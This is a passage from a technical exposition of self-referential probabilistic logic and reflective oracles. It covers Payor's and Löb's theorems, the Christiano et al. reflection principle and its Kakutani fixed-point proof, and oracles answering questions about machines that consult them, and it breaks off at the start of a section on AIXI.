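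In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to derive the two rules within the logic of Christiano and colleagues, which was already known to be consistent. The derivation assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it. Demski commented that this is false. Let L be equivalent to "P(L) < 1". If P(L) were below 1, the distribution would assign probability 1 to "P(L) < 1", because it does so for every true strict inequality about its own probabilities. It would then also assign probability 1 to L, which is a contradiction. So P(L) is 1, although L is false and has no proof. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but standing by some of its core intuitions.

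More usefully, Kumar's post extends the argument to groups whose members need different degrees of confidence before they cooperate. Let e be the highest of their thresholds. Each member cooperates if it is confident enough of the statement "if the probability that everyone cooperates is above e, then everyone cooperates". If the members share one probability function that obeys Demski's rules, the lemma proves that they all cooperate. A commenter considered members who are likely, but not certain, to cooperate when this condition holds. The system then proves only that cooperation has some probability, and Demski replied that what the members actually do depends on how good their probability estimates are.

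### Trust without belief

Demski returned to the subject in November 2025, in *Comparing Payor & Löb*. He calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability" and □(□x → x) "trust", so trust is the belief that one's belief in x is reliable. Line 2 of Payor's proof shows that belief implies trust. Löb's theorem, stated inside T, gives the converse, so trust and belief are equivalent when □ means provability. This equivalence is the Löbian obstacle in other terms.

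With B in place of □, a reasoner can be nearly certain of B(x) → x without being confident of x. A meteorologist who puts the chance of snow tomorrow at 2 per cent can be confident that the estimate is a good one, and this confidence does not make snow any likelier. If x is the claim that it will snow, the meteorologist is nearly certain of B(x) → x simply because B(x) is almost certainly false. Such trust is easy to obtain, but we can infer little from it about cases in which the reasoner does become confident of x.

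One commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* objected to the word "reliability" and preferred "hope". For an agent whose actions affect x, the implication □x → x describes a willingness to bring x about once the agent believes x will happen. If x is bad, this is harmful fatalism, as with the program that defects because it has found a proof of defection.

Removing the Löbian obstacle also removes some uses of Löb's theorem. A proof-based agent can secure a desirable x by making it provable that □x implies x. Löb's theorem then gives □x, and x follows. Demski describes a general decision procedure of this kind, which searches for the best outcome that provably follows from each action and takes the action whose outcome is best. The procedure is fragile, because whether two agents cooperate can depend on whether they reason in Peano arithmetic or in Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic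 is sound. The difference should hardly matter to a reasoner who thinks both theories are very probably sound. But the procedure relies on trust being equivalent to belief, so it does not carry over to probabilities.

Payor's lemma makes up for part of this loss. In Critch's strategy, an agent cooperates if it knows that everyone would cooperate if they all believed that everyone was cooperating. This is a fixed strategy for a known game, and someone must define "cooperate" beforehand. Demski looked for a general procedure in which trust in a good outcome, rather than belief in it, would lead to that outcome. Under provability, the trust-based and belief-based procedures are closely related, but their equivalence itself follows from Löb's theorem, and Demski had no procedure to propose for the probabilistic case.

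## Building a probability distribution that describes itself

Armstrong's counterexample and Demski's lemma both concern systems with beliefs about their own probabilities. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, released as a draft in March 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed that such a system can exist. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, and the four spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that might work. They proved that a probability distribution over the sentences of a language can exist when the language has a symbol for that distribution, and that the distribution can be right about its own values to any finite precision.

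Campbell-Moore argues that banning sentences that refer to their own probabilities would restrict the language too much. To express "Annie is certain that Billy has some degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1", a language must quantify over sentences. If it can also express ordinary arithmetic, the diagonal lemma produces self-referential sentences. People also say such sentences by accident. For example, a candidate for prime minister who doesn't know that he will win might say that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today.

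### Coherent distributions

The construction starts with a theory T and adds a symbol P to its language. The symbol stands for a function that takes the code of a sentence and returns a number. T's axioms do not mention P, so they don't restrict which function it is. The letter P will also stand for the actual function that assigns a probability to each sentence of the extended language. Inside quotation marks, P is the symbol.

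Christiano and colleagues call P coherent if there is a probability measure over models such that P(φ) is the measure of the set of models in which φ is true. (A model is a structure that makes every sentence of the language either true or false.) Three conditions are meant to capture the same idea without mentioning models:

- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), for all sentences φ and ψ.
- P(φ) = 1 if φ is a logical truth.
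- P(φ) = 0 if φ is a contradiction.

Every coherent P meets these conditions. For example, the models of φ divide into those in which ψ is true and those in which it is false. For the converse, *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* describes a way to build a theory at random. The procedure goes through all the sentences in a fixed order and skips any that earlier choices settle. It adds each remaining sentence with its conditional probability given those choices, and otherwise adds its negation. The resulting theory is consistent, settles every sentence, and contains φ with probability P(φ). Since every consistent theory has a model, the procedure defines a measure over models.

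Readers of the walkthrough could not prove from the three conditions that equivalent sentences, such as p ∧ q and q ∧ p, have equal probabilities. One of them proposed adding this as a condition, and showed that the condition about contradictions then follows from the other two.

The construction also requires P to give every theorem of T probability 1.

### The reflection principle

Coherence does not connect the symbol P with the function P. A coherent distribution can have P(φ) = 1 and still give "P(φ) = 1" probability 0. The reflection principle provides the connection. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

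if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(φ) is 0.62, for example, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, and also that it lies between 0.6199 and 0.6201. The theorem needs to cover sentences φ that themselves contain the symbol P. The first draft accidentally left these out, and a reader pointed out that a distribution whose only values are 0 and 1 would then satisfy the theorem trivially.

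A rule in the other direction follows. If P(φ) is above b, the system is certain of this, so it gives "P(φ) ≤ b" probability 0. The same goes for values below a. Therefore

if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

One commenter found this the strangest part, because any probability above zero guarantees that such a statement is true. The two rules don't quite match, since the first uses strict inequalities and the second allows equality. As a result, the system accepts slightly too many strict inequalities about itself and slightly too few non-strict ones. It can be certain that P(φ) < b when P(φ) is exactly b, but not when P(φ) is above b. A reply in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* calls the limitation modest, since programmers never rely on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers either.

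### The 0.3 sentence

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". There are three cases:

- If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) < 0.3. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) > 0.3. This refutes G, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the principle makes the system certain only of intervals around 0.3, such as 0.29 < P(G) < 0.31. None of them settles whether P(G) is below 0.3.

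So P(G) is exactly 0.3. Since G is provably equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3", the system also gives that statement probability 0.3, and it gives 0.7 to "P(G) ≥ 0.3". From the outside we can see that G is false. The system cannot be more confident that G is false, because a lower probability for G would make G true.

The contradiction returns if the principle also covers closed intervals. If P(G) = 0.3, then P(G) lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 1, so the system would be certain that P(G) ≥ 0.3. This would refute G and force P(G) to be 0, leaving no possible value for P(G). Including only the upper endpoint fails in the same way for a sentence equivalent to "my probability is at most 0.3".

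### Why such a distribution exists

One can find the right value for G alone by hand. But the principle applies to infinitely many sentences at once, which can refer to each other's probabilities in any pattern. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani, which applies to maps that send each point to a set of points.

Let A be the set of all coherent distributions over the extended language that give T's theorems probability 1. Each member of A assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1, so it is a point in an infinite-dimensional cube. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that describe P correctly, meaning that whenever a < P(φ) < b, Q gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1. Q need not agree with P about anything else. P satisfies the reflection principle if it describes itself correctly, that is, if P belongs to f(P). Kakutani's theorem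 guarantees that such a P exists under four conditions.

1. A is non-empty, convex and compact. T has a model, and the distribution that gives probability 1 to everything true in that model belongs to A. An average of two coherent distributions is coherent, which makes A convex. Compactness means here that every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a member of A. The whole cube is compact by a theorem of Andrey Tychonoff, and A is a closed part of it.
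2. f(P) is never empty. Take a model of T and let the symbol P stand for the actual function P. Every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b then holds in the model, so the distribution that gives probability 1 to everything true in the model describes P correctly.
3. f(P) is always convex. If two distributions are certain of a statement, so is any average of them.
4. The graph of f is closed. Suppose that P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly. Then Q has to describe P correctly. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large n, because the inequalities are strict. So Qₙ is certain of the statement for all large n, and Q is certain of it too.

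The fourth condition fails for closed intervals. If Pₙ(φ) rises towards 0.3 from below, every Qₙ can be certain that P(φ) < 0.3. The limit Q is then also certain that P(φ) < 0.3, although P(φ) equals 0.3 in the limit.

The sentence G shows why f must return a set of distributions. If P(G) is below 0.3, every Q in f(P) gives G probability 1, and if P(G) is above 0.3, every Q gives it probability 0. On a plot of Q(G) against P(G), the graph drops from 1 to 0 at 0.3. An ordinary function with this jump could miss the diagonal, where Q(G) = P(G). But when P(G) is exactly 0.3, f(P) contains distributions with every value of Q(G) from 0 to 1. These values form a vertical line that connects the two parts of the graph and crosses the diagonal at 0.3.

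The second condition relies on T having no axioms about P, since such an axiom might rule out some of the functions in A. A commenter worried that this would weaken set theory, because its axioms for forming sets couldn't mention P. He argued that the proof could be extended to let these axioms mention P, because a standard model of set theory remains a model whichever function the symbol P stands for.

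### How close this comes to a truth predicate

By Tarski's theorem, no formula in a language like this one is true of all and only the language's true sentences. One standard response is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language, and another is to leave sentences such as the liar neither true nor false. In the excerpt MIRI published, Christiano and colleagues object that the second approach gives the language no way to test whether a sentence is undefined and puts no limit on how many sentences are undefined. Many harmless statements about self-reference lose their truth values along with the paradoxical ones.

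A probability symbol preserves much more. Even G has a definite probability, and the system assigns probability 1 to arbitrarily tight bounds around it. If P(φ) = 1, the system assigns probability 1 to "P(φ) > 0.99", "P(φ) > 0.999" and so on, and if P(φ) = 0, it does the same for the corresponding upper bounds. For sentences with probability 0 or 1, P therefore works almost like a truth predicate inside the language. However, a sentence can have probability 1 and still be false. One example is the sentence L from Demski's reply to Kumar, which is equivalent to "P(L) < 1".

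A critic in the discussion of the 2013 draft suspected that the proof implicitly uses a richer language, because it does not show that the original language can define the function P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* answers this objection by constructing a distribution that is defined by a formula of arithmetic and satisfies the reflection principle for that same formula.

### What the construction costs

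Kakutani's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give a way to find it. A different proof couldn't make the distribution computable, because no computable distribution is even coherent over a theory like Peano arithmetic. If a program could approximate P(φ) to any precision for every sentence φ, one could run it on each sentence until the approximation ruled out either 0 or 1. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

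The limit-computable distribution is therefore close to the best possible, but its design is odd. Its algorithm first searches for a proof in T that the distribution does not behave in some particular finite way. If it finds one, the distribution behaves in exactly that way. A consistent T cannot contain such a proof, so the search never succeeds, and T cannot rule out any finite pattern of behaviour. The second of Kakutani's conditions so holds for a definable P. As a result, an agent reasoning in T can also prove very little about its own probabilities. A commenter thought this harmless as long as the system has no dogmatic false beliefs about itself, because it can learn its probabilities by observation.

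Another drawback is that the system's separate tolerances do not combine into one exact statement. Since P(L) = 1, the system is certain that P(L) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and above every other number of the form 1 − 1/n. But it is also certain of L, and so certain that P(L) is below 1. Any finite number of these beliefs are consistent, but all of them together imply that P(L) is below 1 by less than every fraction 1/n, which is impossible for a real number.

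*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this example to prove that every distribution of this kind gives probability 0 to the standard numbers. The distribution puts all its weight on models with extra numbers larger than every ordinary one, whose reciprocals are small enough to fill the gap. The proof requires the measure over models to be countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive cases holds is the sum of their probabilities. The same post also constructs a measure that is only finitely additive and satisfies the principle on standard models. This changes only what the probabilities measure, so they still follow the same pattern.

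Campbell-Moore describes the pattern as a bad failure of the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "some number up to n has property F". Here the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that some n satisfies P(L) < 1 − 1/n, but probability 0 to the claim that such an n exists below any given bound, however large. The same pattern causes trouble for an agent that can postpone a task forever.

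### Certainty about the principle itself

P satisfies the reflection principle, but according to *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, the 2013 draft shows that the system cannot assign probability 1 to this fact. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the system cannot assign any positive probability to the claim that P is coherent and satisfies the principle.

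A short proof uses L. Let R be that claim. Assuming R in T, Demski's argument that P(L) = 1 still works, because it uses only coherence and the principle, and it follows that L is false. T therefore proves that R implies ¬L. But the actual P gives L probability 1 and ¬L probability 0, so R also has probability 0.

This argument needs only a single instance of the principle. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) likewise proves that its axioms become inconsistent if "if P(φ) < 1, then P('P(φ) < 1') = 1" is added for every φ. So replacing closed intervals with open ones removes the contradiction only as long as the principle stays outside the system. The impossibility proof ended a plan to give the principle a small initial probability and gain more self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on it.

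Adding a tolerance makes each instance harmless. For each φ and each positive ε, the system is certain that if a < P(φ) < b, then P gives more than 1 − ε to the claim that P(φ) lies between a − ε and b + ε. If it gave some probability to an exception, it would also give some probability to a < P(φ) < b, so P(φ) would in fact lie between a and b, endpoints included. It would then be certain that P(φ) lies in the wider interval, and certain that it gives this claim more than 1 − ε, which leaves no probability for the exception. Armstrong's version of D3 has the same two tolerances.

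An agent would want to believe this about all sentences at once. A commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible if ε is small enough, but the proof had not been written up. A weaker principle about expected values does make such a general belief possible. It requires only that the system's expectation of its own estimate equal that estimate, so the system may assign probability to overestimates and underestimates that balance out. For a suitable class of quantities, some distribution satisfies this principle and assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

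### Beliefs about actions the agent will not take

The principle also barely restricts probabilities conditional on unlikely events, which matters when an agent uses P to make choices. A commenter on the 2013 announcement gave an example. Let K be equivalent to "P(K) < 0.1", so that P(K) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, while action B yields 5. Action A seems clearly better, with an expected payoff of 9. But there seems to be a coherent distribution that satisfies the reflection principle and under which the agent is certain to choose B, while K is more likely than not given that the agent chooses A. Under that distribution, the expected payoff of A given that the agent chooses it is less than 5, so the agent does choose B.

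Another commenter had found similar problems and saw no easy remedy. Requiring the principle to hold under the assumption that the agent takes a given action, for each possible action, runs into trouble because the agent takes whichever action it rates best. If it chose A and knew its own beliefs, it would have to believe that it rated A best, which is not how it actually rates A.

### Truth-teller sentences

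A high probability for G makes G false. Maurmann's *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers the opposite case, a truth-teller sentence H equivalent to "P(H) > a" for some a strictly between 0 and 1. If P(H) is above a, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, and so to H. If P(H) is below a, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, and so gives H probability 0. P(H) can also be exactly a. On a plot like the one for G, the graph jumps from 0 to 1 at a and crosses the diagonal three times.

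The reflection principle does not determine which of these values H gets. Kakutani's argument also works when restricted to the distributions that give H probability 1. Any Q that correctly describes one of them gives probability 1 to P(H) > a, and therefore to H, so f maps each distribution in this set only to distributions in the set. The same is true of the distributions that give H probability 0. Some distributions that satisfy the principle therefore give H probability 1 and others give it probability 0, with no evidence either way.

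Proof-based systems do not have this freedom. If T proves that H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Maurmann tried to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem because he hoped it would settle the truth-tellers in the same way. The imprecision that stops Löb's argument also leaves the truth-tellers undecided. An agent that trusts its own probabilities may therefore hold some self-fulfilling beliefs only because of which fixed point it happens to have.

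### Ranges of probability

Campbell-Moore avoids the contradiction without any tolerance, by not requiring every sentence to have a single probability. Her semantics adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences are evaluated in stages and the liar sentence never receives a truth value. She starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a measure that represents how likely an agent in that world considers each world to be. For example, suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls, and someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. In the world where the ball is blue, the agent assigns measure one half each to the blue and red worlds.

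The first stage assigns truth values, in each world, to the sentences that do not mention truth or probability. The next stage can settle sentences about the probabilities of those sentences, and so on. Suppose an agent considers three worlds equally likely, and ψ is so far true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. "P(ψ) ≥ 0.3" is then true, because the first world alone contributes a third. "P(ψ) ≥ 0.7" is false, because the probability of ψ cannot exceed two thirds. "P(ψ) ≥ 0.5" remains undecided until ψ is settled in the third world. If that never happens, the probability of ψ remains a range from one third to two thirds. Later stages never change truth values already assigned, so the process eventually reaches a point where another stage changes nothing.

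Self-knowledge can be exact in this system if it is expressed using a truth predicate. If "P(φ) ≥ a" is true, then P gives it probability 1. This principle holds in any structure where the agent in each world is certain of its own measure. It doesn't lead to a contradiction because the truth predicate does not apply to undecided sentences and the principle does not constrain them. The semantics also satisfies a version of the Gaifman condition if the measures are countably additive.

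The drawback is a loss of information about self-referential sentences. If the process starts with nothing evaluated, it never decides the 0.3 sentence in any world, so the sentence's probability ranges from 0 to 1, whereas Christiano and colleagues obtain exactly 0.3. An agent that has to act on such a sentence would need another rule to choose a number in that range. However, the agent's beliefs about whole numbers can be about the ordinary ones, since every world in the semantics contains only those.

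### Calculi for a probability symbol

Cieśliński and colleagues ask which laws of probability a system can include as axioms about its own probability symbol, and they present two calculi. The first has only the finite laws of probability, and Demski's axioms follow from it. It is true under an interpretation in the standard numbers, and it proves no mathematical theorems beyond those of its background theory.

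The other calculus adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each particular number, that the number lacks it. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction, so they recommend only the finite calculus as a basis for studying further principles.

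The distribution of Christiano and colleagues has the same defect in its beliefs about L, even though their construction never assumes the Gaifman condition. The finite calculus avoids the defect but provides hardly any self-knowledge. If P(φ) lies between 0.61 and 0.63, for example, the axioms don't require the system to recognise this. An agent with only these axioms would therefore know the laws that its probabilities obey but not what most of those probabilities are.

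## Building an oracle that answers questions about machines that consult it

The distribution of Christiano and colleagues assigns probabilities to sentences, but an agent and its successor are programs. To judge a successor, an agent needs to know how likely each of its possible outputs is, and the successor may itself be predicting other agents of the same kind. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) extended self-description to programs like these. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult during a calculation. Theirs answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that consult the same oracle.

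A program can often predict another by running its code, but this fails when two programs try to predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because a program with one can predict ordinary programs but cannot, in general, predict other programs that use the oracle.

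### Queries and answers

The programs here are probabilistic Turing machines, or "machines" for short. A machine can flip coins and consult the oracle, and if it halts it outputs 0 or 1. A query (M, x, p) consists of a machine M, an input x and a threshold p, which is a rational number between 0 and 1. It asks whether M, run on x with this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For machines that halt with probability 1, an oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions on every query:

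- If M outputs 1 on x with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 on x with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes or no, and may choose at random with any odds.

The queries of Fallenstein and colleagues had no separate input. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) added one, but this changes little because a machine's code can contain its input. The examples below leave it out.

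The oracle makes each random choice independently, even when a machine repeats a query. Otherwise a player in Matching Pennies could make the same query as its opponent, learn which random answer the opponent received, and win every time. Because the answers are independent, the probability of a yes to each query completely describes the oracle.

A machine can use the oracle to find another machine's output probability by binary search. It asks about the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. If a threshold exactly equals the true probability, the answer can be random, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the search still converges to the correct value.

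These conditions closely resemble the reflection principle. Both allow some freedom at the bound, where the distribution over sentences assigns intermediate probabilities and the oracle answers at random.

### A machine that contradicts the oracle

A theorem of Stephen Kleene, the counterpart for programs of the diagonal lemma for sentences, shows that a machine can have access to its own code. So there is a machine C that queries the oracle on whether C outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

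An oracle that always gives the same answer to this query cannot be right. If it always answers yes, C always outputs 0, so the correct answer is no. If it always answers no, C always outputs 1, so the correct answer is yes.

Now suppose that the oracle answers yes with probability r. C then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If r is above 1/2, C outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The oracle must then always answer no, so r would have to be 0.
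- If r is below 1/2, C outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then always answer yes, so r would have to be 1.
- If r is exactly 1/2, C outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this query with a fair coin flip, and C outputs 1 half the time. Even if C asked the same question 1,001 times and did the opposite of the majority answer, the same three cases would leave only r = 1/2. Other machines can still get definite information about C, because the oracle always answers yes for the threshold 0.49 and no for 0.51.

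If the threshold is 0.3 instead of one half, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7. Likewise, the sentence G has probability 0.3 and its negation has probability 0.7.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The right answer to a query depends on how a machine behaves, which may depend on the oracle's answers to other queries. Fallenstein and colleagues deal with all these dependencies at once. They represent an oracle and the machines' behaviour by two lists of numbers. One list gives query(M, p), the probability that the oracle answers yes to the query (M, p). The other gives eval(M), which should equal the probability that M outputs 1.

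In these lists, a machine's description includes its current state and the contents of its tapes, so a single step of M leads to what counts as another machine N. This allows the proof to describe behaviour one step at a time. Starting from any pair of lists, it defines which new pairs are compatible with it. The new value of query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. It can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new value of eval(M) depends on M's next step:

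- If M halts, the value is its output, 1 or 0.
- If M takes an ordinary step to N, the value is the old eval(N).
- If M flips a coin to choose between N and N′, the value is the average of the old eval(N) and eval(N′), weighted by the odds of the coin.
- If M consults the oracle and goes to N′ on yes and N on no, the value is q · eval(N′) + (1 − q) · eval(N), where q is the old probability of a yes to M's query.

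Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a pair compatible with itself exists, just as it did for the self-describing distribution. The freedom at the threshold is again essential, because the required answer jumps from no to yes as eval(M) passes p.

The rules look only one step ahead, so it remains to show that eval(M) describes what M eventually does. Applying them t times shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within t steps. As t grows, this gives

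P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M halts with probability 1, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M) is exactly the probability that M outputs 1. The conditions on query(M, p) then make the oracle reflective.

Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof for finite sets of queries. It applies if the machines in the set consult the oracle only about queries in the same set, and only a limited number of times. The proof turns each query (M, p) into a player in a game. The player can say "no" for a payoff of p, or "yes" for a payoff that on average equals the probability that M outputs 1. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The players' answers then meet the conditions for a reflective oracle, because each player says yes if this probability is above p, says no if it is below, and may mix the two if they are equal.

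The game also needs extra players to supply the answers that the machines receive. If the player's own move served as the oracle's answer, the player for C would always say no, because saying yes would make C output 0. Each extra player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an opponent, with payoffs that force it to say yes exactly as often as the original player does, so the game for C has three players. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will find suitable answers for such a set, so the difficulty of computing a reflective oracle comes from having to cover all queries at once.

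### Machines that never halt

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. The inequality above allows eval(M) to be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. If it is 0.6, the oracle answers yes for every threshold below 0.6 and no for every threshold above it, just as it would if M always halted and output 1 with probability 0.6. This amounts to splitting the 0.2 probability of running forever equally between the two outputs. For a machine that stays in one state forever, the rule requires only that eval(M) equal itself, so any value is possible.

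Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, describes this as filling in the output that a machine fails to produce. An earlier version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 however the oracle behaves, so users had to exclude all other machines. Fallenstein points out that no oracle could do this screening for machines that consult it, because such a machine could ask whether it will run forever and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers.

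Definitions differ slightly on what the oracle may do with the missing probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) requires a single cutoff q between the two bounds for each machine and input, and the oracle may answer at random only when the threshold equals q. Leike and colleagues also allow random answers at any threshold strictly between the bounds, which would be 0.5 and 0.7 for M. A binary search can then end at different values on different runs, so they use its average result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) returns to a single cutoff because it extends more easily to machines with more than two possible outputs. Each output then has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must sum to 1.

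### Approximating an oracle

The fixed-point proof gives no method for finding an oracle. Leike and colleagues found a program whose guesses converge to one, which makes that oracle limit computable. The program lists all possible queries in a fixed order and then searches in stages:

1. At stage k, it considers candidate oracles that cover only the first k queries. A candidate gives each of these queries a probability of yes that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
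2. It tests a candidate by running the machines in those queries for k steps each, using the candidate's answers. A run counts as producing no output if it takes longer or makes a query beyond the first k. Each use of the oracle also loses a little probability, to allow for rounding. The results can therefore underestimate how often a machine outputs 0 or 1, but cannot overestimate it. The program rejects the candidate if even these underestimates contradict one of its answers.
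3. If a candidate passes, the program tries to extend it to stage k + 1, changing each earlier value by at most half of 1/2ᵏ. If no extension passes the next test, it backtracks and tries a different candidate.

The search can always continue, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded values pass every test. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program can backtrack to any given stage only finitely often. It therefore settles on an infinite sequence of candidates, and Leike and colleagues prove that their limit is a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues add further tests so that the limit has a single cutoff for each machine, input and output.

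Stopping this program at any time gives a provisional probability for each query it has reached. If the program never again backtracks past stage k, the values at that stage are within 1/2ᵏ of their final values. But nothing indicates whether it will backtrack, so the provisional values have no guaranteed accuracy.

A variant of C shows that waiting for a fixed number of steps cannot solve this. Let Cₙ be a machine that runs the search for n steps and then reads the provisional probability of yes for the query "does Cₙ output 1 with probability above one half?", using 1/2 if the search has not reached that query. Cₙ outputs 0 if that probability is above one half, and 1 otherwise. It always halts and uses no randomness, so its output is certain and the final oracle must always answer the query correctly. If Cₙ outputs 0, the correct answer is no, but the provisional probability of yes was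 above one half. If Cₙ outputs 1, the correct answer is yes, but the provisional probability of yes was at most one half. In both cases, the provisional probability after n steps is off by at least one half.

A limit-computable oracle is therefore useful to a program that can keep revising its conclusions. For any finite set of queries, the program's estimates eventually come as close as desired to the oracle's probabilities and stay there. A program that has to commit to an answer at a given time has no guarantee that its estimates are close by then.

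No reflective oracle is computable in the ordinary sense. Leike and colleagues consider a machine that could compute, to within one third, the probability that the oracle answers yes about it, and would then do the opposite of the likelier answer. C, by contrast, receives only a random answer from the oracle. The new machine's output would be certain, so the oracle would have to always answer yes or always answer no about it. An error of one third is too small to confuse these cases, so the machine would contradict the oracle.

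The same argument shows that a limit-computable reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If a machine could use it to decide which programs halt, the machine could find out when the approximation had settled, compute the oracle's answer about itself, and do the opposite.

### Many oracles fit the definition

C has the same output probability under every reflective oracle, but other machines do not. Let E be a machine that asks whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half, and then repeats the answer. It outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, E outputs 1 with probability r. There are again three cases:

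- If r is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer yes, so r is 1.
- If r is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer no, so r is 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, so r can stay at 1/2.

All three values are consistent, and each occurs in some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find an oracle that meets the conditions on all the others. Suppose we fix the oracle's answer to E's query as yes. E makes no other query, so it always outputs 1, which makes yes the correct answer. The oracle therefore meets the conditions on this query as well. The same reasoning works if we fix the answer as no or as a fair coin flip.

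One reflective oracle can therefore assign probability 1 to E outputting 1, while another assigns probability 1 to E outputting 0. Each is correct when E consults it, so running E with one would not show that the other is defective. The truth-teller sentence H has the same three possibilities, and in both cases the theory has no rule for choosing among them. In the search by Leike and colleagues, the choice depends on incidental details, such as the order in which the program tries candidates.

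Machines that never halt allow even more variation. If a machine runs forever on every input, an oracle can treat it as though it output 1 on input n when the nth ordinary program halts and 0 when it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues show that one can choose such values freely and still complete the oracle consistently. Some reflective oracles therefore contain the solution to the halting problem for ordinary programs, and by the argument above they cannot be limit computable. So limit computability doesn't follow from the definition of a reflective oracle, although some reflective oracles have it.

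All reflective oracles agree about machines that halt with probability 1 without consulting an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if an ordinary program can compute the probabilities of a distribution over sequences to any chosen precision, then some machine can sample from that distribution no matter which reflective oracle it uses. They leave open whether any other distributions have this property.

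Because oracles can disagree, a prediction is reliable only if the predictor and the machine it predicts use the same one. If an agent's oracle always answers yes about E, but its successor runs E with an oracle that always answers no, the agent will be certain of the wrong output. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players in a game. The choice of oracle can also determine which equilibrium those players reach. They consider the assumption more sensible for an agent that predicts itself, since the agent can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

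## Using reflective oracles to make agents that predict themselves

An agent can use a reflective oracle to find the output probabilities of a machine whose code it has. But it rarely has the code of the world around it, which may contain other agents, so it has to learn from experience which machine it faces. The standard method is to assign probabilities to a list of hypotheses and update them by Bayes' rule, which works if the true hypothesis is on the list. However, an ideal Bayesian agent is usually more complex than anything on its own list, so no hypothesis there correctly describes its own behaviour or a world with other agents like itself.

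### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It uses a method of prediction due to Ray Solomonoff. Each hypothesis ν is a program that generates observations, possibly at random. Its initial weight is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The predictor ξ is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses, so for every hypothesis ν and every sequence x of observations,

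ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x).

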